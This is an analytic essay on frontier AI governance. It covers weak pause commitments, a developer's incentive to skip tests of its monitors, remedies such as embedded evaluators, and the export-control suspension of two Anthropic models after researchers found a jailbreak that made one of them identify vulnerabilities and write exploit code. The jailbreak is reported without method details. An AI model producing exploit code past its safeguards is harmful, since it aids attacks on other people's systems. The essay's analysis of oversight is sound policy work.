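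The scores are less damning than they look, because the benchmark was what stakeholders might expect of a high-risk industry, and a company's framework doesn't show what it does in practice. But a company that copied the best practices of all its peers would have scored 51% overall and 75% on governance, so companies could have improved their governance a lot without waiting for new research. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit.

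The wording of the pause commitments matters more for enforcement than the scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. A company that has promised only to consider pausing can continue development without breaking its commitment. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law may encourage companies to write "may consider pausing" instead of "will pause".

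A company can also withdraw a firm promise. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. (Its top score dates from before this change.) Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. That may be true, but a pledge to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the company, and competition is the main reason it would.

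OpenAI kept its commitments, but its 2025 Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is better than relaxing the requirements quietly, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively. If one company relaxes its safeguards because a rival has done so, a third can point to both, and each can say it has added little to the existing risk.

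People can also ignore a threshold without changing it. OpenAI's on-call staff let an evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June, and the company had reportedly received warnings that its training approach could lead to a hacking incident. Better wording helps little if people face no consequences for ignoring a warning.

### Why a developer might avoid looking

If a developer has to act only when it finds a gap, it has a reason not to look for one. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to run a new test of its monitor. There is a one in five chance that the test will reveal a gap, and the developer would then have to restrict its agents for a month at a cost of $9 million. If it skips the test and there is a gap, there is a 1 in 50 chance of $1 billion in harm, of which the company expects to pay a tenth. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the restriction would prevent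 the harm.)

| | Run the test | Skip the test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to the company | $1.8 million | $0.4 million |
| Expected cost to everyone, including the company | $1.8 million | $4 million |

Running the test is better for society, but the company saves $1.4 million by skipping it. To remove that incentive, the expected penalty for skipping has to exceed $1.4 million. The fine must therefore be above $2.8 million if the chance of being caught is 1 in 2, and above $28 million if the chance is 1 in 20. California's maximum of $1 million would be too low even if the state caught every skipped test.

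Larger fines are one way to deter violations. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 included penalties tied to a company's global annual revenue, rising with repeated violations. Making detection more likely also works, which is one of the best arguments for having outsiders inside the company. The example leaves out reputational damage, which could deter the company more than a fine, but only if the public finds out about the violation.

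Competition adds to the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". He wrote that his own company's six-week training delay in November was "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google had meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks.

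### A remedy for each failure

No single check deals with all of these failures.

| Failure | Remedy | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Executives overrule a sound doubt | Individual vetoes and board oversight | Everyone involved may share the same commercial pressure |
| Staff see a flaw but nobody acts | Protected reporting | Staff may not have noticed the flaw |
| The developer doesn't look, or outsiders can't check its claims | Embedded outside evaluators | They may have no power to stop anything |
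| Evaluators depend on the developer | Licensing and independence rules | Few people are qualified to do the work |
| A rival gains by skipping safeguards | Shared standards | A company can leave a voluntary scheme |
| The developer ignores every warning | A government power to halt the system | Officials may use it badly |

OpenAI already has an internal veto for its most important training runs, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but neither lets the public check what a company says about itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run or will see the run begin. Its writer still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company mentioned a delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law can therefore make a voluntary pause more believable,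 but it protects investors and can't show whether the pause was long enough.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company and have access similar to an employee's. Amodei wants the law to require them, and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic already works with some. Reviewers who arrive after a report is finished mostly see the tests the developer chose to run. An embedded evaluator who attends meetings can notice that engineers planned a test and then dropped it, the failure in the example above.

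However, evaluators can have access to a system without the authority to restrict it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that the evaluator in a proposal OpenAI published in June could not block a deployment. Most of what the scheme needs, including the institutions that would do the assessing, does not exist yet. A sensible compromise would let evaluators impose a short restriction on their own, perhaps for three days, and require a regulator to approve anything longer.

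Somebody also has to decide who is qualified to evaluate. On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed two California bills on this subject that had passed the legislature and were headed to the governor. Lehane describes SB 813 as a process for designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet rules on independence, transparency and accountability. OpenAI would prefer federal requirements, and has also supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill. Illinois' SB 315 appears to be mainly about disclosure, since Amodei groups it with the transparency laws of California and New York in a June 2026 essay.

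Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that each frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator to publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. The duty to publish is valuable because Anthropic could have blocked METR's review of Opus 4.6. But an auditor the developer chooses and pays still has a reason to be lenient. A public body could weaken that reason considerably by assigning the auditors and paying them from a levy on all developers.

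Shared standards address developers' fear of losing ground to rivals. Lehane says that OpenAI wants to develop voluntary standards with other laboratories, starting with how they monitor their models, and that these should complement the law rather than replace it. According to InfoCom, Amodei welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, but argued that one company going back on its word is enough to put the public at risk.

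### Who can order a halt

The European Commission has the clearest legal power. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under Article 93, it can then request that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it.

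Article 93 also lets the Commission make a developer's commitments binding. If a developer offers to keep an agent offline until a repaired monitor passes a particular test, the Commission can turn that offer into a legal obligation. This would solve the problem of restart conditions that only the developer can judge. But restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model affects its availability in the EU, and would not stop a training run in California or prevent staff there from using a model the company has never released.

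Federal law in the United States has no equivalent, and SB 53 lets California seek fines but not switch off a model. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which developers may voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says Government Should Be Able To Block New* notes that the order did not require developers to seek approval. Ten days after the order, the government still used export controls to stop two models.

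### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which had the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence.

On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

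The government acted because a safeguard was in doubt. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. This account is Anthropic's own, and the company says the Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the security concern.

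The legal basis is known because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it was an "is informed" notice, with which the department can tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a certain export. The department cited two provisions:

- **15 CFR 744.22**, a regulation on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including China and Russia
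- **50 USC 4817(b)(1)**, a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security

The first fits poorly, since the order covered nearly all foreign nationals and did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The larger question is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and receives a reply. The user never sees the model's weights or source code, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. But programmers can also reconstruct source code from finished software, and the rules do not treat showing finished software to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23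 June.

The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, ending a standoff that lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

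*US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports the reasons Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave for lifting the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and tell the government about malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

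### What the suspension got wrong

The government restricted access before investigating, as nuclear regulators do. That was defensible for a model with exceptional hacking abilities, but the rest of the procedure was poor. The letter did not specify which safeguard had failed or what would settle the matter, so Anthropic had to guess what it needed to prove. The scope of the restriction was also based on the limits of export law rather than on the safety concern. An American could have used the same technique, and a way around Fable's safeguards revealed little about Mythos, which had fewer of them.

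Anthropic says the gap wasn't material. When it released Fable, the company said that some jailbreaks would get through. It relied on several layers of defence to keep them narrow or expensive, and on monitoring to catch the rest, so a narrow jailbreak was to be expected. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, would have been a much better reason to stop the model, but nobody had found one. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

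If that account is right, a suspension of a few days would have been enough to compare Fable's results with those of other models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company was defending its product, but probably no frontier model would meet a standard that rules out any model with a single narrow jailbreak.

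Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed how severe a jailbreak must be before somebody acts. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The last column below roughly applies that scale to the Amazon technique, using Anthropic's description.

| Criterion | What it measures | The Amazon technique |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Low, since weaker models could do the same |
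| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works for | Low, since it unlocked one borderline behaviour |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn it into an attack | Unclear; the prompts were simple, but the vulnerabilities were minor and already known |
| Discoverability | How easily somebody can obtain the technique | Unclear; researchers had found it by the third day after release |

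A scale like this would have let the government explain its concern and Anthropic respond to it. But the first criterion has the same flaw as frameworks that measure risk against competitors. Each time another company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, the same jailbreak scores lower, even though the harm it enables has not changed. The scale should also measure absolute harm.

The government can also obtain a delay through an informal request, which leaves even less to challenge than a secret letter does. Thomas and colleagues report that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners that same month because the government asked it to. Critics called the choice of "trusted" companies unfair and opaque.

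### The proposals of 30 November

Two days before the suspension, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block models. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) reports that he limited this power to four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The power would have applied only to deployment, so the government could not have used it to stop the training or internal use of a dangerous model.

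Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further. He wrote that safety depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". His five principles for legislation are:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or outside testers that they license, carry out mandatory tests.
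3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones.
5. Capabilities may not advance past certain limits unless safeguards improve to match.

The government could block training and internal use as well as release. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile summary, says this power would be "subject to a defined administrative process". Companies would remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules.

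Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes their call for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people can't understand it. They propose that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards as their models approach each successive capability limit.

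Amodei's version, a power to block a model for unacceptable risk, is more useful when a safety case is in doubt because it could apply at any time. Under a rule that applies only when a model passes a limit, nothing forces the developer to stop if somebody finds six weeks later that the safety case relied on a faulty test, since the model has passed no new limit.

Enforcement would still depend on who has the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, the default is to pause when the evidence is unclear, and a law could do the same by requiring the developer to show that the risk is acceptable. This is safer because the developer holds most of the evidence, but it gives officials more power, so it needs limits. For example, the law could let the regulator halt a system for seven days if it states in writing which claim is in doubt and what the evidence against it is. A longer halt would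 need an independent panel's approval and conditions for restarting.

None of this is law. On 30 November, Stanton (2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*) described American AI legislation as largely stalled, although Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders want a bill, which the White House may well resist. The measures closest to passing are three export-control bills, which cover chips and chipmaking equipment rather than safety cases. Anthropic and OpenAI both support them, and lawmakers were negotiating to add them to a defence bill due by the end of 2026.

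### Objections to a power to halt

When Amodei first proposed a blocking power, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Critics have since done so, including Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil. Le Pogam argued in November that only rich laboratories can afford the lawyers such rules require, so the incumbents would write the rules and keep others out.

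The proposals partly answer this by exempting small companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* says that Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and exceed a certain size, for instance by making over $500 million from AI. A start-up would grow for years before the rules applied to it. The exemption doesn't help a company that is just reaching the frontier, which would face the full cost while competing against firms that already have compliance departments.

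Hot Air claims there is a different kind of capture, in which the organisations likely to do the evaluating have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The article is a polemic and infers a great deal from personal connections. But AI safety is a small field, and Anthropic's independence criteria would allow a reviewer that earns 90% of its income from AI companies. A law should set a stricter limit and let a developer object to an evaluator with links to a rival.

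Le Pogam also objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. This is somewhat unfair, because Amodei asked for safeguards against arbitrary decisions in June and for a defined process in November. Still, the suspension of Fable shows why the concern is justified. It also weakens the argument for doing nothing, because the government halted the models without a law written for the purpose. Officials can still halt models without such a law, but the company then has fewer protections.

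Delay also has drawbacks. Partners were using Mythos to help defend computer systems, and they lost it for two weeks or more. A halt should therefore allow exceptions for uses that the doubt doesn't affect. Amodei's waiting period applies only to using a new model to build others, and the 14-day version that Anthropic is trying exempts safety work.

Other critics think the rules would be too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz says Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good practice and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, and he calls Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a developer could satisfy every evaluator and still run a dangerous system. That is a reason to set the limits lower, but it isn't an argument against giving someone the power to enforce them.

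The hardest objection to answer is foreign competition. Trump has argued for lighter rules on the ground that China might catch up, and Amodei himself puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. If a company trained two frontier models a year, waiting periods of 60 to 90 days each would total four to six months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. But even a net loss of three months a year would erase the lead in two to four years if Chinese developers didn't slow down too.

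Amodei's answer is to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, and protect model weights from theft. These measures might preserve the lead, but American safety rules would then depend on how well export controls work. They also wouldn't affect Chinese models already available to American users. When the government lifted the controls on Fable, Isaac Harris, who runs the non-profit Frontier Security Institute, said it was still unclear how Washington would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards.
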